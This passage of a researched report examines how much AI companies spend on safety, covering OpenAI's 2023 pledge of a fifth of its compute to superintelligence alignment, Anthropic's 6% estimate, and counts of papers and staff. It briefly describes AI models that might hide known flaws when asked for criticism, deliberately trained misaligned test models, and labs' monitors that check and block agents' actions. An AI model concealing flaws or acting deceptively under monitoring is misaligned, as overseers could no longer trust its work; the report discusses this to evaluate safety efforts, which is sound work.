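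A target based on results would be better if anyone could measure the results. Regulators can count accidents involving ordinary products, but a lack of accidents proves very little about a catastrophe that has never happened. According to Bengio and colleagues, the tests that might be used instead are themselves an unsolved research problem. Funders can still pay for results that they can describe in advance. The 2024 version suggests that governments also offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. These suit a defined goal, such as a tool that detects a particular kind of deception, better than basic research, where nobody can yet say what success would look like.

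A requirement to prove safety gives a company a reason not to release a dangerous model, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has done the years of research that the proof would need. A spending target funds that research, though meeting the target isn't evidence that a company's models are safe. Bengio and colleagues asked for the one-third target alongside legal standards and "if-then" commitments, in which a company states beforehand what it will do if a model shows a specified dangerous ability.

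A simple number does have a political advantage, because people can remember it, compare companies by it and ask for it specifically. VentureBeat put the call for one third first in its list of the 2023 paper's proposals, ahead of model registration and legal liability, and 18 months later CBS News was still asking labs what share they devoted to safety. A request for "adequate" safety funding would have given reporters no figure to ask about, and any company could have called its spending adequate.

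Foreign aid has had a similar target since 1970, when the United Nations first asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income. Most have never reached it, and it measures money given rather than poverty relieved, but campaigners still use it to rank governments, and ministers still have to explain why they fall short. This is possible because statistical offices publish figures for both national income and aid, whereas AI companies rarely publish a research budget broken down by purpose.

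## What did OpenAI promise in 2023, and did it deliver?

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research programme that was one part of its safety work, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The programme would study how to align AI systems much smarter than people, that is, how to get them to follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment.

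OpenAI closed the team ten months later. People who knew the team's work say it never received close to a fifth of the compute. OpenAI says the promise covered safety work across the whole company and still stands. The four years end in July 2027.

### What the promise covered

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever stated the promise twice, in slightly different terms. They first wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and dedicating a fifth of its secured compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team's work. Later they wrote that the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". In the same passage, they called the team OpenAI's main bet in basic research and said they expected many other teams to contribute, from developing new methods to putting them into use.

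Leike confirmed the wider version that summer in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Wiblin suggested that a new team with so many chips might have about the most compute per person of any team. Leike replied that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He said another team that was good at running methods at scale might end up using much of it.

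The purpose was still narrow. Leike and Sutskever wrote that the new work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, disinformation, bias and other harms, so those efforts would not count towards the promised fifth. But the third proposed in the October paper was for safety and ethical use in general.

Secured compute included the chips that served ChatGPT's customers as well as those used for research. As with the hypothetical lab in the first section, a fifth of that total could at first equal more than a third of research compute.

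The word "secured" also increased the total from which OpenAI's fifth would be calculated, because it included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, as Leike confirmed to Wiblin. If a company has 100,000 chips running and 50,000 on order, a fifth of its secured compute is 30,000 chips, or 30% of those it can use today. OpenAI could hardly have provided the full amount on the first day, and the announcement gave no date by which it would.

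News reports described the pledge less precisely than OpenAI had, as they later did with the call for a third to go to safety. The South China Morning Post described the base as the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". This left out OpenAI's words "to date", so a reader could easily think that the pledged fifth included chips OpenAI had yet to buy.

Leike and Sutskever set a public test for the programme's scientific goal, but none for the promised compute. Success would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence, that the problem had been solved. Leike said in another interview that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

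### Why the plan needed so many chips

The programme's leaders wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. They did not expect a few dozen people to solve the problem by hand, so they planned to run this system on vast amounts of compute and have it work out how to align its more capable successors.

To get that far, the team first had to train such a system on tasks whose results are hard for people to judge, for instance by having other AI systems help the human judges. It then had to check the trained system by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

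Leike explained the reasoning to Daniel Filan (2023) in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. Researchers would hand over their work one type of task at a time. Once AI systems did 99% of it, people would do only the remaining 1%, so the same staff could produce about 100 times as much research, or about 1,000 times as much at 99.9%. The team had around 20 people that July, and Leike thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. The rest of the growth would come from what he called "millions of virtual people", since running extra copies of a model takes only more chips, not the years needed to train new researchers.

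Leike said the strategy was to "turn compute into alignment", and he also saw uses for compute before such a system existed. A model that criticises another model's work gives better criticism if it can write several versions and keep the best. Automated interpretability, in which one AI system tries to explain the internal parts of another, could cover all of a very large model with enough chips.

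Filan doubted that this would work. He suggested that a system creative enough to solve alignment might already be dangerous, and that if OpenAI could align that system, there might not be much left for it to solve. Leike answered that the system could do a lot of good on small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment for a paper, without pursuing long-term goals of its own. It would first help align a slightly better version of itself, and each version would take on harder problems than the last.

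Filan also worried that people would train the system to produce research that only sounded right to them. Leike thought the team could measure this by planting a subtle flaw in a piece of work and showing reviewers either the sound version or the flawed one, chosen at random. The team would count how often reviewers spotted the flaw with and without help from an AI system. It would also test how well the model could tell the two versions apart after training for that task, and how often it mentioned the flaw when asked for criticism. If the model could usually detect flaws but seldom mentioned them, its help couldn't be trusted.

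Experiments like these can run on existing models and need far less compute than a virtual workforce, so the plan called for modest amounts at first and very large amounts later. Leike told Wiblin that none of the methods available then was ready to run at scale. He told Filan that OpenAI had tried GPT-4, its best model at the time, on alignment research and found it not very useful. He allotted roughly two years to the open research problems, after which the work would be mostly engineering. If the team had used little compute in its first year, that alone would not have shown that OpenAI was neglecting the team.

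### Why a fifth?

When Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%, Leike said the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. But if it were much larger, he said, people would doubt that OpenAI could keep the promise and still train state-of-the-art models. He called the commitment the largest single investment in alignment so far and thought it might exceed all the others combined. At the launch he had posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

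The figure was not based on an estimate of how much compute the research would need. Leike told Filan that the team did not know, and that the answer might be much less than a fifth or a lot more. The call for one third was not based on such an estimate either, though Leike at least explained his choice in public.

One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than its investment in alignment. Wiblin added that a fifth of the compute secured so far might look small next to the compute of later years. Leike replied that it should be compared with other spending on alignment, and that by this measure the increase was much more than threefold. He also pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to promise anything.

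His answer shows that alignment research would grow, but it doesn't settle the listener's question. Leike said that superintelligence might arrive in less than four years and that the team would then have to change its plan. The faster capabilities advance, the sooner the team needs results, and a fixed amount of compute doesn't make up for the lost time.

Leike's solution was to ask for more compute. He told both interviewers he was confident the team could get extra compute if it had a good use for it. He added to Wiblin that if more chips were all it took to solve alignment, "we've mostly won". When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the proportion at a fifth as it bought new chips, Leike said it depended on how things went. OpenAI had therefore promised a fixed amount, and anything beyond that would be at the company's discretion.

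### What a fifth could amount to

Even the fixed amount was unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2024) quoted a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

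The confusion arises because "compute" can mean either chips or the work that chips do. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips. If it set aside 20 of them for all four years, the programme would have 20 chip-years of work each year and 80 in total. If it instead set aside a fifth of the work the 100 chips can do in one year and spread that over the four years, the programme would have 5 chip-years each year and 20 in total.

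The larger amount fits OpenAI's sentence better. The 100 chips can do 400 chip-years of work over four years, and a fifth of that is 80 chip-years. The smaller amount makes sense mainly if OpenAI had bought a fixed amount of computing time, such as a set number of hours on a cloud company's machines.

The table below shows how both amounts shrink as a share of a growing total. C is the work that the capacity secured by July 2023 can do in one year. The figures are calculated assuming that OpenAI uses C in the first year and that its total compute then triples every year. Tripling is close to Josh You's estimate for OpenAI's recent growth, but actual growth since 2023 may have been different. Except in the first row, each figure is a percentage of all the compute OpenAI uses in that period.

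| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute (assumed) | C | 3C | 9C | 27C | 40C |
| A fifth of C, reserved throughout | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| A fifth of C, spread evenly over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of C, with 2% of C in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
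| A fifth of all compute in every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last row shows how a casual reader would have understood the pledge in 2023, and it comes to 40 times as much compute as an even spread. OpenAI never promised that much, because the words "to date" in the pledge exclude that reading. The three rows above the last are all defensible interpretations of what the company wrote, though their first-year amounts differ by a factor of ten.

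The result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If OpenAI's total compute only doubled each year, a reserved fifth of its first-year compute would be 2.5% of the total in the fourth year. If the total quadrupled each year, that share would be 0.3%. At any of these rates, a company could meet the exact terms of such a promise while safety's share of its compute fell by at least seven eighths.

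### The team's ten months

In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

Leike explained his departure in a series of posts. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", and said the research was getting harder and harder to do. Leike had defended the promise in interviews the summer before and made this complaint under his own name, so the claim that the team was short of compute doesn't depend on anonymous sources. But he gave no percentage in the posts that Fortune quotes.

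The more detailed account depends on anonymous sources. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said OpenAI had not set the promised compute aside, and that the team got its compute through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

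Researchers at OpenAI could also apply for "flex" compute, extra chip time for projects that came up between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said that the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

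Five sources said the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal but said he regretted his part in it after the staff rebelled. Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. One person disputed this account and said the shortage had existed from the start.

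If the five are right, the promise depended on one executive's influence and lapsed when he lost it, whereas the sixth's account would mean that OpenAI never budgeted for it. Either way, managers reconsidered the budget every three months, and OpenAI seems not to have protected the four-year promise from those reviews.

Kahn's half a dozen anonymous sources agreed on the main point, and Leike's public complaint supports them, so it is very likely that the team was short of compute and received much less than a fifth. The sources had reason to hide their names. They feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI was then making departing employees sign agreements that let it take back shares from anyone who criticised it. Altman said he had not known of that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

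It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise in those ten months. Kahn's sources knew what the team received but didn't give Kahn a figure, and superintelligence alignment work by other teams would also count toward the promise. An allocation of 5% of C would not be "anything close to 20%", but it would be on schedule if OpenAI meant to spread 20% of C evenly over four years.

The refused requests are stronger evidence than the low total. Leike's plan could explain why a young team would choose to use little compute, but this team asked for more and didn't get it. OpenAI might have had a good reason to refuse, such as poor proposals for experiments, but it didn't give Kahn one. In December 2023 the team published successful experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

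OpenAI presented the end of the team as a reorganisation. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. The move had some merit. Leike had told Filan that he valued working closely with OpenAI's other teams, because if his team was doing its job well, its methods should help to align the next model. Still, Holmes thought critics had good reason to be sceptical that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The reorganisation also made the promise harder to track, because there was no longer a team budget to compare with the 20%.

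More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. This is one former employee's count, and it covers staff rather than compute. But OpenAI would have had trouble making good use of a fifth of its 2023 compute with half the researchers.

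### OpenAI's account

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's posts within days, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep rising to "match the stakes of each new model". They emphasised testing the models OpenAI was building much more than theories of how to make far more powerful ones safe. The 2023 announcement had treated the safety of current models as separate from the programme that would get the promised fifth of compute.

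At the end of May OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. Altman's membership raised concerns that the company would be policing itself, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

In a letter of 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other US senators put twelve questions to Altman (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The first was whether OpenAI planned to honour its public commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating instead.

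Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company continued to uphold the commitment, and that it had always applied to safety efforts across the company rather than to one team. NDTV reported his letter along with a post that Altman published the next day. The terms of the promise changed slightly with each restatement that summer.

| Date | Who | Share | Of what | For what |
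|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI's announcement | 20% | Compute secured by that date | Superintelligence alignment |
| 22 July 2024 | Five US senators | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| 31 July 2024 | Kwon | At least 20% | Computing resources OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company |
| 1 August 2024 | Altman | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

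Kwon had a fair point about the team. The 2023 announcement did say that many teams would contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin the same thing when he had no reason to make excuses for the company. People who took the fifth to be the Superalignment team's own budget read more into the announcement than it said, although the sentence near its top suggested that reading.

Kwon's answer was harder to defend on what the compute was for. In 2023 OpenAI promised it for aligning superintelligence and listed its other safety work as additional. By 2024 all of that work could count toward the pledge. The senators had made this easier for Kwon by asking about AI safety in general. They had also asked for a percentage only if the answer was no. Kwon answered yes, so he could leave the percentage out, and neither he nor Altman gave one.

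The wider definition makes the promise much easier to keep. Leike told Filan that the everyday work of aligning OpenAI's current models, mainly by training them on human feedback, had moved to other teams after ChatGPT's success. More than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred, were working on it, while Superalignment had about 20. If OpenAI counts that work as safety, it may have been devoting a large amount of compute to "safety efforts" before it promised anything. In the first section, counting training from human feedback, a borderline item, as safety doubled the invented lab's safety share.

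Altman's post also left out the word "secured". Taken literally, it committed a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources, with no date attached (the last row of the earlier table), which is far more than the company had promised. He probably meant to repeat the old promise, since he introduced the sentence with "as we said last july", but someone who read only the post would not have known the original figure was much lower.

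### Can OpenAI still keep the promise?

On paper, OpenAI could have ignored the promise for three years and still made up the total in the fourth. If its compute has tripled every year and it promised a fifth of C in total, that amount is less than three days of its compute in the fourth year. If it promised to reserve a fifth of C throughout the four years, the total is about eleven days.

OpenAI may also have met the smaller versions of its pledge without trying. If all safety work counts, an even spread requires only 0.5% of its compute over the four years, and a reserved fifth requires 2%. OpenAI may spend less than the roughly 6% of research compute that Anthropic estimated for itself, but its share would have to be very low to miss the 0.5% target.

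The announcement most naturally suggests that OpenAI would set aside, from the start, a fifth of the chips it had secured by July 2023 for the alignment of superintelligence. If that was the promise, OpenAI almost certainly didn't keep it in the first ten months. Keeping it would have required other teams to use most of the reserved chips on the same problem while OpenAI refused requests from the programme's own researchers, and nobody on either side has described that happening.

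Providing the compute late would not have made up for the loss either. Leike and Sutskever wanted methods for controlling superintelligence before anyone built it, and they had planned to spend the early years learning how to use large amounts of compute well. Even if a burst of compute in 2027 met the pledge on paper, it could not replace experiments that the team wanted to run in 2024.

An outsider would need three figures from OpenAI to settle the remaining dispute: how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and how much it has used for other safety work.

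## What share do AI companies spend on safety now?

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published the share of its resources that goes to safety. On 17 September 2026 it estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese labs seem to publish no comparable number, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence such as counts of blog posts and papers.

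### Anthropic's 6%

The estimate came out days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company wanted other labs to measure the same things. Anthropic chose compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which would make it useful in an agreement to slow down.

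Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so the chips that serve Claude's customers don't affect it. According to IT之家, Anthropic left out of its safety count a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous activity, and any projects that make models both safer and more capable. Training from human feedback does both, so most of it presumably falls outside the 6%.

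Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for these reasons. The rule also makes the number more believable, because a company that wanted to look generous would do the opposite. Westover and Sheffield recommend erring in the same direction when classifying work under a limit on capabilities research. They would rather label some harmless work "capabilities" than miss real capabilities work.

The omissions would have to be very large to close the gap with the best-known targets. For Anthropic to reach a third of research compute, dual-purpose projects would have to account for another 27% of it. If classifiers alone made up the difference, they would need compute equal to 41% of Anthropic's research compute, because their compute would also be added to the total. Reaching a fifth would take 14% in dual-purpose projects or 17.5% in classifiers. A lab that counted all the training that shapes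 its models' behaviour might reach a fifth or even a third.

Two outlets disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports that safety made up about 12% of the research that Anthropic's AI systems carried out, which would mean that its safety teams rely on AI systems more than its other teams do. EconoTimes reports that 12% of all research compute went to AI-driven research of any kind, not just safety. EconoTimes' version seems more likely because Anthropic discussed capping the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would require measuring how much they use. Both outlets give the same 6% figure.

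### What one week can show

Anthropic's 6% figure covers only one week in mid-July, and a safety team's share of research compute can change a lot when a large model is being trained. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If one run used all of that in ten weeks, it would take up about half of the company's research compute during those weeks. A safety team that always got an eighth of the remaining compute would have about 6% of the total during the run and 12.5% after it ended. So 6% can't be taken as Anthropic's normal level without knowing what else the company was training that week.

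The share could also have changed since then, because Anthropic is quickly reorganising how it does research. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If safety teams and capabilities teams hand work to AI systems at different speeds, their demand for chips will also change at different speeds. Anthropic said it would expect its numbers to shift if the labs coordinated on pacing, meaning deliberately slowing development of the most capable models.

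Nobody outside Anthropic had checked the estimate when it was published. The company called its measurements prototypes and said comparisons between labs would need common methods and independent verification. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, which could affect whether anyone can audit such a share.

Even so, there is little reason to think Anthropic inflated the number. It is less than a fifth of what Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for in 2023, which is unflattering for a company that advertises its commitment to safety. Anthropic does have an interest in a low number, because it wants an industry-wide agreement and a low starting point strengthens the case for one. But a reasonable working assumption is that Anthropic devoted between 5% and 10% of its research compute to safety, strictly defined,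 in mid-2026.

Anthropic's July level is well below both headline numbers. A fifth of research compute would be a little over three times that level, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge was a fifth of a base larger than research compute.

### The shares in dollars

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research compute at $4.1 billion in 2025. It inferred that running models for customers cost roughly another $2.7 billion, or 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue, because the reported gross margin was 40%. Compute therefore made up about $6.8 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in total expenses.

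The table applies several possible shares to those amounts. The first row assumes the July 2026 share also held throughout 2025, which nobody has shown.

| Safety compute at Anthropic, 2025 | Amount | Share of research compute | Share of all compute | Share of total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the July 2026 share | $0.25 billion | 6% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| A fifth of research compute | $0.82 billion | 20% | 12% | 8.5% |
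| A fifth of all compute | $1.36 billion | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| A third of research compute | $1.37 billion | 33% | 20% | 14% |

The last two rows are almost identical because, for a company that splits its compute between research and serving customers as Anthropic did in 2025, a fifth of all compute is almost the same amount as a third of research compute. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth and the later call for a third are therefore closer than they look, at least when a company makes the promise.

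Even the low share, a quarter of a billion dollars, is more than MiniMax spent on all of its research compute in the first nine months of 2025 ($142 million) or Z.ai spent in the first half of that year ($183 million). A third of that compute spending would have been $47 million for MiniMax and $61 million for Z.ai. Epoch's breakdown of the two companies' accounts has no separate line for safety, so their actual safety spending is unknown.

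Anthropic has grown so fast that the 2025 amounts are already out of date. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and outside estimates put research at two thirds or more of that, or about $5.9 billion. At 6%, safety's part would be around $360 million in six months. Josh You estimated third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. If the split stayed the same, safety at 6% would get about $400 million in that quarter, a yearly rate of $1.6 billion, which is more than a third of what the company spent on research compute in 2025.

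So Anthropic now buys more safety compute than the one-third target would have required a year earlier. But if everything outside the 6% is capabilities work, capabilities research gets about 16 times as much compute as safety. Which comparison is the better measure of Anthropic's safety spending depends on whether safety research needs a certain amount of compute or needs to keep up with capabilities.

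The sums committed for future years are even larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If two thirds of that compute went to research and 6% of the research compute went to safety, safety would receive about $32 billion over the life of the contracts. If safety's share of research compute were a third, it would receive about $178 billion.

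The company's managers will decide whether the share rises. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. That legal form obliges it to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, but doesn't set a percentage for safety spending. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely and often criticises it, thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also read it as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

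### What the other labs disclose

OpenAI hasn't published its research compute or the share that goes to safety, but outsiders can estimate its research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. About half of its compute in 2025, or 850,000 chips, went to research and the rest to serving customers. Research took a larger share in 2024. A third of the 2025 research compute would be about 280,000 chips, and 6% would be 51,000. The superalignment pledge can be roughly approximated as a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity, which would be about 21,000 chips, or 2.4% of research compute at the end of 2025.

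Safety spending is less clear in dollar terms. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's audited costs for 2025 as $34 billion, against revenue of $13.07 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron made the figures public, and the Financial Times verified them. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. If compute cost about $17 billion and half of it was for research, a third of research compute would have cost about $2.8 billion, and 6% about $500 million. These estimates don't establish what share OpenAI actually devotes to safety.

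For Google DeepMind and Meta, even the total needed to calculate a safety share is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had around 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably had less than half. That range is too wide to calculate any one company's safety share.

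Some organisations compare the labs' safety practices instead of their spending. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI came first on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers.

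Grades like these cover companies that reveal nothing about their budgets, and they may be a better guide to how a company behaves. But they don't measure the share a company spends on safety. A company can raise its grade by letting outsiders test its models, which takes little of its own compute, and it can run a large research programme that isn't reflected in the practices the reviewers assess. xAI's fall in the ranking and Meta's rise therefore don't show that either company changed its safety spending.

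### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI was expanding the monitoring of its own models, and said this monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", the same percentage as in the 2023 pledge. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its internal settings during training. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the new system covers all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also covers everything that OpenAI's Astra model does, whereas the company had previously monitored only the riskiest runs.

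For every 100 units of compute that a monitored model uses to do its work, OpenAI uses about 20 more to monitor it. This ratio leaves out any training, experiments and other research computing that the system doesn't monitor, so monitoring's share of research compute depends on how much of that compute is monitored inference. If a lab has 100 units of research compute and 30 of them are monitored inference, monitoring adds 6 units, or 5.7% of the new total of 106. If 60 are monitored inference, it adds 12 units, or 10.7% of the new total of 112. OpenAI hasn't said which example is closer to its own case.

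Monitoring also differs from research in that it applies existing methods, and its cost rises as a lab uses more agents. A lab that doubled its use of agents for capabilities research would double its monitoring bill without starting any new safety projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflected internal research, but that describes where the monitored models work and doesn't make monitoring them safety research.

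If OpenAI counted safety work by Anthropic's rule, its new monitoring would probably add nothing to its safety share. Anthropic also monitors its own agents. IT之家 reports that one Anthropic system checks actions before an agent carries them out, and that in August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Such monitoring may do more for safety in the short term than a research project of the same cost, but a company that reports both should list them separately.

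### Counting what the labs publish

Data on publications is easier to get than data on compute. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Lennart Finke tried to estimate the safety share of three labs' research from the titles of their publications. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share changed over time.

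The curves for OpenAI and DeepMind rose, DeepMind's only slightly. Anthropic's fell steadily, which surprised Finke. Finke concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from 2023 and that, judged on recent output, it might rank level with OpenAI. A more innocent explanation, which Finke also offered, is that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may have started to publish more while the amount of safety research stayed the same.

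The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year. If 40% of its work were about safety, a 90% confidence interval based on one year of posts would run from roughly 20% to 60%. With OpenAI's six posts a year, the interval would extend more than 30 points on either side. Fitting a curve through several years narrows these ranges, but Finke added in the version posted to a discussion forum that the companies' intervals overlapped or nearly did. Rounding the model's ratings also loses information. If the model gives each of ten titles a 45% chance of being about safety, none are counted as safety work, though the best guess would be four or five.

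There are also biases that a bigger sample wouldn't cure, and they push in different directions:

- Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program didn't search. This lowers Anthropic's apparent share, and may explain part of its decline.
- DeepMind publishes a lot of work in the natural sciences that has little to do with its Gemini models. These papers enlarge the total and make its safety share look smaller.
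- All three companies keep most of the research that improves their best models to themselves, which makes safety look larger than it is.
- A blog post on a company's front page and an entry in an index of papers may stand for very different amounts of work, yet each counts once.

The third of these is the most damaging. Suppose a lab runs 100 projects on its language models, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects but only 12 of the other 90. Safety makes up 10% of its language model research but 40% of its publications. If the lab also publishes 60 papers on biology and weather, safety's share of its publications drops to 10%, which matches the true share for language models only by coincidence.

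One commenter on the forum argued that the question could not be answered from public data, since what matters is the share of work on frontier language models and little of that work is published. Finke suggested that successful results would surely appear after about six months. The commenter replied that labs rarely share research that improves their leading models, though many still publish safety work that has commercial value. That seems right, so a change in a company's publication policy could look like a change in its priorities. Finke mentions that safety researchers at DeepMind have complained that it is hard to get resources and permission to publish. If so, a looser policy there would raise the company's apparent safety share even if its research stayed the same.

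In an older survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed each paper more carefully but studied a different question. They looked for papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for safety terms in titles, then read the abstracts and sorted the 80 papers they found into categories. They corrected an earlier version because a fault in their code had left out relevant papers.

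Because they collected only safety papers, the survey gives no safety share. Eighty papers would be 10% of a total of 800 and 5% of a total of 1,600. What it does give is a picture of what the labs counted as safety in those years, or at least what they were willing to publish:

| Category | Papers | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% |
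| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller categories | 11 | 14% |

The largest group, with 31 papers, is also the closest to product development, and Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. A count as strict as the one behind Anthropic's 6% might exclude many of these papers, and excluding all of them would reduce the total to 49.

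The survey found few papers on safety topics that companies have weak commercial motives to study. It found one on deliberately building small examples of deceptive or otherwise misaligned models, two on designing systems to be safe from the start, and none on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues expected no great increase in companies' incentives to work on these three topics. They also found no papers on limiting the damage that a disobedient model could do. The survey predates today's models by more than two years, so it is weak evidence of the present mix, but two labs with the same safety share could be funding very different research.

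### Counting staff

Headcounts would avoid the problem of unpublished work because they include researchers whose results never come out, but there appears to be no reliable current count for any frontier lab. The best figures are those Jan Leike gave for OpenAI in 2023. They put its safety staff at about 20, or at least six times that if the people aligning its existing models are included.

Counting staff by job title would add its own errors. It would leave out an engineer who trains models and spends one day a week testing them for dangerous abilities, and it could include someone with "safety" in their title who writes rules for customers and does no research.

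A staff count tends to overstate a lab's safety share, but staffing has a limited effect on the share of money, which is what the 2023 call for a third was about. Epoch's 2025 breakdown has Anthropic spending $2.9 billion on staff and everything else besides compute. If all of that went to research, which is a generous assumption, the research budget would be $7 billion, 59% of it compute. If safety had 6% of the compute and 20% of the rest, it would have about 12% of the money. With the same 6% of compute, Anthropic would have had to devote about 72% of its non-compute spending to safety to reach a third of the money, and about 40% to reach a fifth.

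## How large is safety's share of AI research worldwide?

About 3% of the AI papers published from 2019 to 2024 concerned safety, on a broad definition. Safety's share of spending is harder to calculate because there seems to be no published total for the world's AI research spending, but enough funders and companies disclose figures for a rough estimate. A worldwide figure has to include more than the frontier labs, because universities write most of the papers and philanthropists are the largest identifiable source of money for safety research outside companies.

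### Where the figure of 1–3% came from

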